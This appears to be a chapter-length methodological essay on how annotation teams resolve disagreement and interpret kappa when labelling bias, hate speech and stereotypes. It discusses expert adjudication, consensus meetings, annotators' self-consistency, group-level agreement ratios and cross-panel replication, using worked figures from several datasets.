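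When the two annotators disagreed, one of two experts decided. Both experts were final-year doctoral students who studied extreme political behaviour, had three months' experience of annotating hate speech and had developed the project's codebook. They could see both annotators' labels and choose any category, including one that neither had picked.

The average pair of annotators agreed on 78% of tweets, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54. Agreement was lowest for criticism, at 0.27. The experts decided the labels for 4,478 tweets (22%).

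The experts tended to move tweets out of the neutral category. On the disputed tweets, 34% of the annotators' votes were for "neutral", compared with 29% of the experts' decisions. Because the two annotators had chosen different labels, one of them must have chosen "neutral" on about 68% of these tweets. The experts accepted that choice at most 43% of the time.

Hostility accounted for 31.6% of the votes and 35% of the decisions. The number of annotations for each hostile tweet shows where its final label came from.

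| Annotators who had chosen "hostility" | Final hostility labels |
|---|---|
| Both | 2,339 |
| One | 1,454 |
| Neither | 105 |

The experts therefore decided 1,559 of the 3,898 hostility labels, or 40%. When exactly one annotator had chosen hostility, the experts also chose it about 51% of the time. Most of the rise in hostility labels came from the 105 tweets that neither annotator had considered hostile. The experts may have noticed subtle hostility that the annotators missed, or they may have had a lower threshold for hostility.

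In 347 cases (7.7% of the disputed tweets), the experts chose a category that neither annotator had selected. Most often, one annotator had chosen hostility, the other had found nothing, and the expert chose criticism. Both annotators may have missed the correct category, given how poorly they agreed on criticism. But the experts could see both labels, so they may have chosen a compromise.

These figures can't show that the experts were right, because the only standard for comparison is the experts' own decisions. The experts developed the codebook, so they were well placed to say what its categories meant, but that doesn't make them authorities on whether a tweet is prejudiced. Only one expert decided the label for each tweet, so the figures also don't show whether the other expert would have agreed.

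Vidgen and colleagues conclude that the 347 cases show both the "fundamental ambiguity" of hate speech annotation and the need for experts. The first conclusion weakens the second, because an expert can choose a label for a truly ambiguous tweet but can't discover the correct one.

Some wrong labels also remained after this process. Vidgen and colleagues examined 340 tweets on which their trained classifier disagreed with the final label, and judged that the classifier's label was probably better for 58 of them (17%). The share of wrong labels in the whole dataset is probably far lower, because they checked only these disagreements. But the experts never saw tweets on which both annotators had made the same mistake.

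### Consensus meetings and an outside check

*StutterStigma-TR* (Dölek and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) presents a dataset of 6,019 Turkish posts about stuttering, each labelled as stigmatising, supportive or neither. Four annotators with clinical and academic experience of stuttering divided the posts among themselves, so most posts had only one initial label. The annotators flagged difficult posts, and the team settled these through discussion in meetings.

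To measure agreement, all four annotators independently labelled 645 randomly chosen posts before discussing them. They were unanimous on 427 (66.2%), split three to one on 178, and had no three-vote majority on 40 (6.2%). Fleiss' kappa was 0.66. If the other posts were similar, the annotators would have disagreed on about a third of them. Many of these may never have been discussed at a meeting, because an annotator who feels sure of a label has no reason to flag the post.

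Two of the four annotators were doctoral students who also worked as lecturers, one was a master's student, and one was a master's graduate who stutters. In a group of mixed seniority, junior members may defer to senior ones even if nobody has the final say. Teams can check for this by recording everyone's labels before the meeting and counting how many each person changes.

Dölek and Sadeghzadeh also had 750 randomly chosen posts labeled by an adult who stutters and had taken no part in the annotation or the meetings. This person matched the final label on 628 posts (83.7%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. The votes on the 645 posts imply that the average pair of original annotators matched on 81% to 82%. The outsider agreed with the final labels about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, which is good evidence that the labels don't merely reflect one team's habits. But one person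 can't represent everyone who stutters, and the 122 mismatches don't show who was right.

The kappa of 0.62 is oddly low for that level of agreement. If the 750 posts had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, chance agreement would be about 34% and kappa about 0.75. Either the sample's labels were much less balanced than the dataset's, or one of the figures is wrong.

Unlike a vote or a super-judge's ruling, a meeting can reveal why people disagree. Wang and colleagues consider meetings a more robust way to resolve disagreements than majority voting and think too few teams use them. But meetings take longer, and the result can depend on who argues best. An outside check doesn't change any labels, but it is the only one of these methods that tests the team's shared assumptions.

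Teams can also learn from disagreements without meeting about each one. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a senior expert decides each disputed item, and the team then finds and revises the standards on which raters keep disagreeing. Most of the raters did not help write the standards, so their disagreements can reveal wording that only the people who wrote it understand.

### When seniority helps

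The three annotators in the earlier example are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. When they split two to one, the majority is also right 80% of the time, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the majority's votes and leaves the evidence of a single annotator. A senior adjudicator who decides these sentences alone therefore improves the labels only if they are right about more than 80% of them.

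A senior annotator who labels 95% of the split sentences correctly raises the accuracy of the whole dataset from 89.6% to 96.8%, but one who labels only 70% correctly lowers it to 84.8%. Split sentences are usually harder than average, so an annotator who does well on ordinary sentences won't necessarily improve the dataset.

The case for senior adjudication is strongest when the adjudicator can point to a rule. Vidgen and colleagues give the example "It's not fair to blame Chinese scientists, blame their lying government", which contains both counter-speech and hostility. Under their codebook, hostility takes precedence when a tweet contains both, so an annotator who chose counter-speech had missed this rule. An expert who knows the codebook well will catch the mistake, and anyone else can check the correction against the rule.

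The argument for senior adjudication is weaker when the guidelines don't settle the label. The same codebook treats a statement that the Chinese Communist Party hid information about the coronavirus as criticism, but "It's just like the CCP to hide information" as hostility. An expert has to judge the tone of the many tweets that fall between these examples. In StereoBias, someone had to decide whether it is unfair to claim that Black people don't get into nature. Without a rule about what makes a belief unfair, a senior annotator's answer is one more opinion, but it outweighs the other three. If qualified people are evenly divided on such sentences, a second senior annotator would give a different label about half the time.

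When one person decides all the doubtful sentences, the labels tend to be more consistent. This can make them easier for a detector to learn, but the detector then learns that one person's threshold for bias and stereotypes.

Seniority also doesn't supply missing local knowledge. If StereoBias's senior annotator was Indian too, the review may have missed the same American allusions.

### Checks on the adjudicator

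The most informative check is to have a second person adjudicate some of the same sentences without seeing the first decision. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, did something similar for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Adjudicators reviewed passages that an annotator or a language model had flagged, or that the researchers suspected for other reasons. Two adjudicators reviewed some of these passages.

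Pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of 114 passages, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05 because nearly all their verdicts were "error". At least one expert judged 24 passages free of errors, but both experts did so for only two of these. Pairs of fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence, agreed on 67% of 203 passages. Cecil and Freedman advise treating adjudicators' decisions as another view of the data, not as the truth. Adjudicators could disagree even more about stereotypes, since experts can settle many medical questions by consulting reference works but can't settle what is unfair that way.

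A second adjudicator needs to judge only a sample of the sentences on which the annotators split. If both adjudicators independently decide 200 of these sentences, chosen at random, and agree on 80%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether the labels depend heavily on who adjudicates.

The second adjudicator should also decide without seeing the annotators' votes, at least at first. The votes and the reasons for them are useful evidence, but seeing them can sway an adjudicator towards the majority or a compromise. Adjudicators could record a blind decision, then read the votes and reasons and record any change of mind. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), which isn't about bias, describes a blind adjudicator who decided the 15 of 98 items that weren't unanimous. One of the study's validation scores fell from 0.950 after an earlier,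 one-sided adjudication to 0.900 against the new labels.

Teams should also publish the override rate, the share of adjudicated sentences on which the senior annotator overruled the majority. If three annotators each make independent mistakes on 10% of sentences, a senior annotator who is always right will overrule the majority on 10% of the sentences that split them. The rate should be somewhat higher in practice because split sentences are harder. A rate near 50% would suggest that the senior annotator interprets the definition differently from the others. The direction of the overrides also matters, as in the East Asian dataset, where labels moved from neutral to hostility.

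A low rate of changes to proposed resolutions isn't proof of quality. For *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), two authors independently made 117 judgements about tests of AI systems and disagreed on 27. The first author proposed a resolution for each disagreement, and the second accepted 26 and changed one. The second author may have accepted most of them because they were right, or because it is easier to approve a colleague's proposal than to reopen the question. The original answers, proposals and final decisions are public, so readers can check each case.

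For each decision, the senior annotator can write down the rule that settles it or "no rule applies". This helps to separate corrections from opinions. The share of decisions marked "no rule applies" shows how much of the adjudication was personal judgement, and the sentences with that mark show where the guidelines need work. If the team can't agree on a new rule, it can publish the annotators' votes for those sentences as soft labels.

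Adjudication can't correct unanimous mistakes unless someone selects those sentences for review. Cecil and Freedman used a language model to select passages, and it flagged 389 in which no annotator had found an error. Adjudicators found errors in most of the passages they reviewed, which also included passages flagged by annotators. A bias project could use a model in the same way, as long as people make the final decisions, since models tend to flag too much. It could also review a random sample of unanimous sentences to catch mistakes that the model shares with the annotators.

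The original votes should stay available after a senior annotator has decided. Vidgen and colleagues published all 40,000 original annotations separately from the 20,000 final labels. In their dataset, changing labels late also left some details missing. Annotators marked threats and dehumanising language only in tweets they considered hostile, and the experts didn't add these details. The 105 tweets that only an expert considered hostile therefore lack them, and another 1,454 have them from just one annotator. A senior annotator who changes a label should also answer any further questions that depend on the new label.

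## What kappa shows when people dispute the concept

A senior annotator can settle which label a sentence gets, but neither that decision nor a high kappa shows that the label measures bias. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers of the same event "may well share the same prejudice" and both be wrong. The problem is worse for words like "bias" and "harm", because people who fully understand a sentence can still disagree about whether the word applies.

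### How a reliable measurement can be wrong

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use a distinction from the social sciences between a construct and its operationalisation. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or bias. An operationalisation is the procedure people use to measure it, such as looking up someone's income or asking three annotators to vote.

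One of their examples is the British benefits system, which calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid in a one-month period starting when the person applied. Someone who was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. The calculation was reliable, since repeating it would give £2,000 every time, but the person actually earned £1,000 a month.

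Repeated measurement removes only some errors. If people measure someone's height many times with a ruler, the readings that are too high cancel out those that are too low. The errors don't cancel in the heights people give on dating websites, because both men and women exaggerate. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper about using language models to grade text, links random errors to poor reliability and systematic errors to poor validity. A team can notice annotators' random errors because they lower kappa, but errors that all the annotators share don't lower it.

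A team can even make its labels less valid by trying to raise agreement. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. One had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotyping, including references to a woman wanting sex. Speakers kept interrupting each other, so the team struggled to decide whether to count an exchange once or three times. They chose to label longer stretches of text because this would increase agreement. Three references in one exchange then counted as one, although the interviewee believed that repetition affects listeners.

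Kappa could be the same whether or not a dataset's labels are valid, so validity needs separate tests. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a study of gender bias in search rankings, lists seven that Jacobs and Wallach describe, and some are easy to apply to labelled sentences. To test convergent validity, a team could compare its stereotype labels with a survey of what Americans believe about each group. Discriminant validity concerns what else the labels capture. If annotators marked nearly every rude sentence as biased and hardly any polite ones, they may have measured rudeness. Labels that cover only insults would fail a test of content validity if the definition of bias also includes patronising praise.

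The right fix depends on whether the measure lacks reliability or validity. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that an unreliable measure may still rest on a sound theory and need only a better procedure. A measure with poor validity might work well for something else. For example, the labels that track rudeness could make a good rudeness dataset if the team renamed them.

### Vague words and contested words

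The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some disputes about the proper use of a word never end, even though people argue reasonably. His examples include art, democracy and social justice. People use these words to praise something that has several parts, and they rank the parts differently. One person judges a democracy mainly by whether voters can remove the government, and another by how equal its citizens are. The people in such a dispute know that others contest their use of the word, and they accept that new circumstances may change how it applies. Gallie added that they must all appeal to a shared model, and that competition between them should help develop what they value in it.

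Vague words cause a different problem from disputed ones. "Tall" has borderline cases, but everyone agrees that only height matters, so a team that needs a cut-off can choose 180 centimetres and nobody has much reason to object. A cut-off for a disputed word like "democratic" would favour one side's values over another's.

"Stereotype" is mostly vague in its plain psychological sense of a belief about a group's members. Annotators may wonder how common the belief must be, or how many members of the group a sentence has to cover, and the guidelines can easily settle both points. If the definition also requires the belief to be harmful or unfair, annotators have to make a value judgment.

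"Harm" is much closer to Gallie's description. It is a value judgement, and it can mean hurt feelings, lost opportunities or damage to a group's standing. Someone who cares most about hurt feelings might see little harm in "Blacks don't get into nature very much", while someone who cares about who feels welcome in a national park might see a lot. On a strict reading of Gallie, "harm" still doesn't qualify, because it isn't a term of praise and people who argue about it have no shared model to look back to.

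Gallie used the model to show that the rivals were arguing about the same thing. Harm has no such model, so people who argue about it may be using one word for several things. A team can check by asking annotators separate questions, such as whether a sentence would hurt the people it describes and whether it could make an employer less likely to hire them. If annotators agree on the answers and see nothing left to argue about, the word was ambiguous. If they agree on the answers but still dispute whether the sentence is harmful, they are weighing the same facts differently.

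Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested concept. "Bias" in StereoBias means unfair discrimination, so any dispute about fairness carries over to the bias labels. This may help explain why kappa was lower for bias than for stereotype.

They also argue that many debates about how to calculate fairness are really about values, and that the mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to take part. An agreement figure can have the same effect. If guidelines define "unfair" in a way that many people reject, annotators who follow them can still reach a kappa near 1, and the people who reject the definition don't affect the figure.

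### One kappa, two kinds of disagreement

Suppose three annotators judge whether 100 sentences contain a stereotype. They all say yes to 40 and no to 30. On the other 30, one annotator says yes and two say no. Observed agreement is 0.80. Half of the 300 votes are yes, so chance agreement is 0.50 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.60.

The lone yes could come from each annotator equally often, on ten sentences each, or from C every time.

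| | Lone yes rotates | Lone yes is always C |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa, A and B | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa, A and C | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa, B and C | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Yes votes by A, B and C | 50, 50, 50 | 40, 40, 70 |
| Sentences with a yes majority | 40 | 40 |

If C is the only annotator who says yes whenever the annotators disagree, A and C agree on 70 sentences. A says yes to 40% and C to 70%, so their chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46, and their kappa is (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.44.

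Fleiss' kappa is the same in both columns because the formula uses only the number of votes for each label on each sentence, not who cast them. Publishing how many sentences received zero, one, two and three yes votes wouldn't distinguish the columns either. The average of the three Cohen's kappas barely differs, at 0.60 when the lone yes vote rotates among the annotators and 0.63 when it always comes from C.

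If the lone yes comes from different annotators, the 30 sentences are probably doubtful cases or slips, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to settle them. If it always comes from C, the majority vote removes 30 of the 70 stereotypes that C found. Suppose the sentences are about women and C is the only woman. The team should then find out why she disagrees, by asking her and recruiting more women, before it publishes the majority labels or trains her to match the others. She may have misread a rule, or she may just have a lower threshold than other women.

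Real data will usually fall between the two columns. If chance determined who cast the lone vote, each annotator would cast it on about ten of the 30 sentences. The chance that any of them would reach 17 or more is only about 2%, so a count that high would be worth investigating.

Tomar and colleagues don't report how often each annotator disagreed with the other two. The kappa of 0.62 for bias is possible even if the same person was outvoted on every split sentence. Releasing each annotator's votes, without names, would show whether this happened.

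### What can produce a high or low kappa

A high kappa may mean that the annotators share a good understanding of the concept, a prejudice, or both. Three people who all believe that a certain group is lazy could agree that a sentence saying so is a statement of fact.

Or the annotators may be reacting to individual words. Some researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed described annotators who took shortcuts, such as judging a text's sentiment from its keywords. Tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which James notes can inflate agreement. To check whether annotators are relying on keywords, a team can add harmless sentences that name a frequently stereotyped group, along with stereotypes that avoid the usual vocabulary. Annotators who rely on keywords will tend to mislabel both kinds of sentence and still agree with each other.

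A low kappa has at least as many possible causes. Harvey and colleagues, who also reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, list unclear instructions, missing context, differences in values, mistakes by annotators and the use of the wrong kind of annotator, such as a language model answering a question about human preferences. The table shows how each cause except the last would ideally appear in the votes.

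| Cause | If the same person labels again | Where the disagreement appears | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Answers change | On any sentence, mainly from a few people | Retrain or replace annotators |
| Unclear rule | Answers may stay the same | On sentences of one type | Rewrite the rule |
| Too little context | Answers often change | On particular sentences, from anyone | Add context or drop the sentence |
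| Different values | Answers stay the same | On sentences of one type, from the same people | Keep the votes, or choose a definition openly |

An unclear rule and a difference in values are the hardest causes of disagreement to tell apart, because people can follow their own reading of a rule as consistently as they follow their values.

Managers often assume that low agreement means the annotators were careless. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which managers treated it as error, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them. This is unfair to the annotators, and it doesn't help if the instructions were unclear, because the next group will have the same trouble.

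### Asking the same person again

Some disagreement between annotators may only reflect individual annotators' inconsistency, as with the procurement experts who changed some of their own answers. Researchers rarely check for this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of these were about machine translation, and only one was about abusive language. When Harvey and colleagues asked an interviewee about checking for it, the interviewee said, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

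Abercrombie and colleagues ran their own test with 50 items from each of four datasets, choosing items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Sixteen people in the United States labelled all the items twice, two weeks apart. In two of the tasks, they judged whether a text was offensive and what sentiment it expressed. In the other two, which were more linguistic, they judged whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) and whether an expression refers to something (anaphora).

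The table's last column is calculated from their averages. On offensiveness, two people disagreed about 31.7% of the time, and one person disagreed with their own earlier answer 25.6% of the time. If individual inconsistency were the only cause of disagreement, the two figures would be equal. The 6.1-point gap, about a fifth of the disagreement, is therefore an estimate of how much comes from lasting differences between people.

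| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier answer | Disagreement due to lasting differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |

Lasting differences account for a larger share on entailment than on offensiveness, which is surprising because most people would consider offensiveness more subjective. With 16 people and 50 items per task, the shares are only rough estimates. Annotators who remembered their first answers would appear more consistent than they were, and those who had sincerely changed their minds would appear less consistent. The sentences were chosen because they had divided people, so ordinary sentences would probably produce more consistent answers. Still, it is probably a mistake to treat every disputed vote about offensiveness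 as a considered opinion.

Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped to sort individual items by the cause of disagreement. An item should be subjective if annotators disagree with each other but are each self-consistent, and ambiguous or difficult if they are also inconsistent with themselves. By this scheme, 18% of the offensiveness items were subjective and 30% were ambiguous. To test the scheme, two researchers read the items and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classification had no significant relationship with the agreement figures.

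The researchers barely agreed on how to classify the items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 for offensiveness and 0.02 for anaphora. The test may therefore have failed because the comparison was poor, and the scheme could still be right. Until there is better evidence for the scheme, relabelling alone isn't a reliable way to decide why a particular sentence divided people.

Relabelling is more useful for checking an individual annotator. C could label the 30 disputed sentences again after two weeks, mixed with others so they don't stand out. A typical annotator in the experiment would repeat about 22 of 30 answers. If C repeated 27 or more, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation.

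The best interval before asking people to label the same items again is uncertain. If it is too short, they remember their answers, but a study of word alignment found that consistency fell steadily as the interval grew from one week to a month. Fifteen of the 56 papers didn't give enough information to work out the interval.

### Agreement within and between groups

If a disagreement follows group lines, members of a group should agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measure this with a ratio:

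group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

They use Krippendorff's alpha for agreement within the group and divide it by a similar coefficient for agreement with outsiders. A ratio of 1 means that group membership makes no difference. If the team from the earlier example recruited more women and they all voted exactly as C did, agreement among the women would be 1 and their agreement with the men 0.44, so the ratio would be about 2.3. If the new women voted as A and B did, C's view would look personal.

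Prabhakaran and colleagues test whether a ratio could be due to chance by shuffling the annotators' demographic details many times and recalculating the ratio each time. They applied the method to DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The 104 annotators, all American, judged whether each conversation was safe. Neither age nor gender had a significant effect alone, but some combinations of race and gender did.

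| Group | People | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The white men agreed with each other partly because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". White women and Asian women both agreed more with people outside their own group than with people in it, so it would be a mistake to treat one woman from either group as its representative.

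These groups are small, and the researchers tested many of them. Only the ratio for white men, a group of nine people, remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The stronger lesson is that comparing only men with women would have revealed no differences.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed D3, a dataset of 4,554 social media posts that about 4,300 people from eight world regions had rated for offensiveness. Region mattered more in this dataset. North Americans had an alpha of 0.143 among themselves and 0.110 with others, a ratio of 1.31. For people from the "Indian cultural sphere", the alphas were 0.103 and 0.099, and the ratio of 1.04 wasn't significant. If the same is true of judgements about stereotypes, the three annotators of StereoBias don't represent a common Indian view, and three other Indians might have labelled many sentences differently.

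The method can't show whether a disagreement is worth keeping. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that a group can also stand out because the people recruited from it had less training.

### Repeating the work with a second panel

High agreement within one panel may not carry over to another. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, tested this with about four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. Panels in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur judged the same videos on the same platform, using 31 emotion labels.

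To compare two panels, they calculate a cross-kappa. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but every pair of judgements consists of one from each panel. If the panels disagree internally, cross-kappa will be low even when they see the videos in much the same way. They therefore also calculate a normalised value:

normalised cross-kappa = κₓ / √(κ₁ × κ₂)

Here κₓ is the cross-kappa, and κ₁ and κ₂ are the kappas within each panel. A value near 1 means the panels agree with each other about as well as their internal disagreement allows.

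| Emotion | Panels | Kappa within each | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The results for contentment show the risk of relying on one panel. Kuala Lumpur's kappa of 0.64 would count as "substantial" and is slightly higher than the kappa for bias in StereoBias. Yet the panel's judgements had no detectable relationship with those from Mexico City. Each panel was fairly consistent, but the two weren't judging the same thing. The figures can't show whether people in the two cities read faces differently or used the label "contentment" differently.

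For awe, by contrast, agreement was poor within both cities, which mostly explains the low cross-kappa. The normalised value of 0.69 suggests that the panels had a fair amount in common once disagreement within each panel is taken into account, so looking for a cultural explanation would be premature.

The method used on faces works for any labels, including those on sentences. Suppose three Americans relabelled part of StereoBias for bias and also reached a kappa of 0.62. A cross-kappa near 0.6 would mean the labels carry over to American readers. A cross-kappa of 0.2 would give a normalised value of about 0.32, which would mean the two panels were using different ideas of bias, even though agreement within each panel was respectable.

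The choice of the second panel determines what the test can reveal. Wong and colleagues suggest comparing crowd workers with annotators the team trusts. If the crowd workers agree among themselves much more than the trusted annotators do, they may be copying from each other or following guidelines that are too simple. Agreement between the two panels wouldn't prove that the labels are valid, because both panels could share a prejudice. A team worried about a particular prejudice should choose a second panel that is unlikely to share it.

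### Asking for reasons

Votes show that people disagree, but usually not what they disagree about. The failed classification by Abercrombie's two researchers suggests that outsiders can't reliably guess, so it makes sense to ask the annotators. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026) presents two collections in which annotators commented in detail on how they had interpreted texts. The paper describes these comments as rich material for finding out why people understand a text differently. Its subject is what expressions refer to and how parts of a text are connected, but this argument applies more widely.

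Annotators' reasons can reveal differences even when their votes match. One annotator might reject the label "bias" for the sentence about Black people and nature because "hardly anyone believes this", and another because "there's nothing wrong with not liking hiking". The team can check the first claim, but the second is a judgement about fairness.

Annotators' reasons can also help show whether they disagree because a rule is unclear or because their values differ, which relabelling can't do. If C writes "I thought jokes counted", the team needs a rule about jokes. If she writes "I know the rule exempts jokes, but this one is still degrading", a clearer rule won't change her mind.

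Annotators asked to explain a label may invent a justification for a choice they made by instinct. Someone also has to sort the reasons into types, which is another annotation task and needs its own agreement check. A team can limit the work by asking for reasons on only a random sample of the sentences that annotators disagreed on, plus a few unanimous ones in case annotators agreed for different reasons.

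### When kappa is the right measure

A prescriptive project can still use kappa to check whether annotators followed a stated rule. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people with detailed guidelines agreed closely, and nobody had to settle the meaning of "hateful" first. In a descriptive project, the researchers argue, kappa can at best show how subjective the task is.

People can dispute a rule without disputing whether annotators followed it. Someone who thinks Meta's ban on dehumanising comparisons is too narrow can still accept a high kappa as evidence that moderators apply it consistently. The distinction is easy to see here because "dehumanising comparison" describes the rule fairly closely. It is harder to see when a dataset calls its labels "bias" or "harm", since readers will assume the labels measure whatever they themselves mean by those words. Narrower label names would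 prevent some of the confusion.

Teams also have practical reasons to want a high kappa. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees often prioritized agreement even when they doubted it was the best sign of quality, because they felt others wouldn't accept their labels without a high figure. One described a gap between "what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing.

For a contested label, a separate kappa for each question behind it would be more informative. Annotators could judge whether a sentence is about a social group, whether it states a common belief, and whether it is unfair. High kappas for the first two questions and a low one for the third would show that annotators agreed about what the sentences say and disagreed mainly about fairness.
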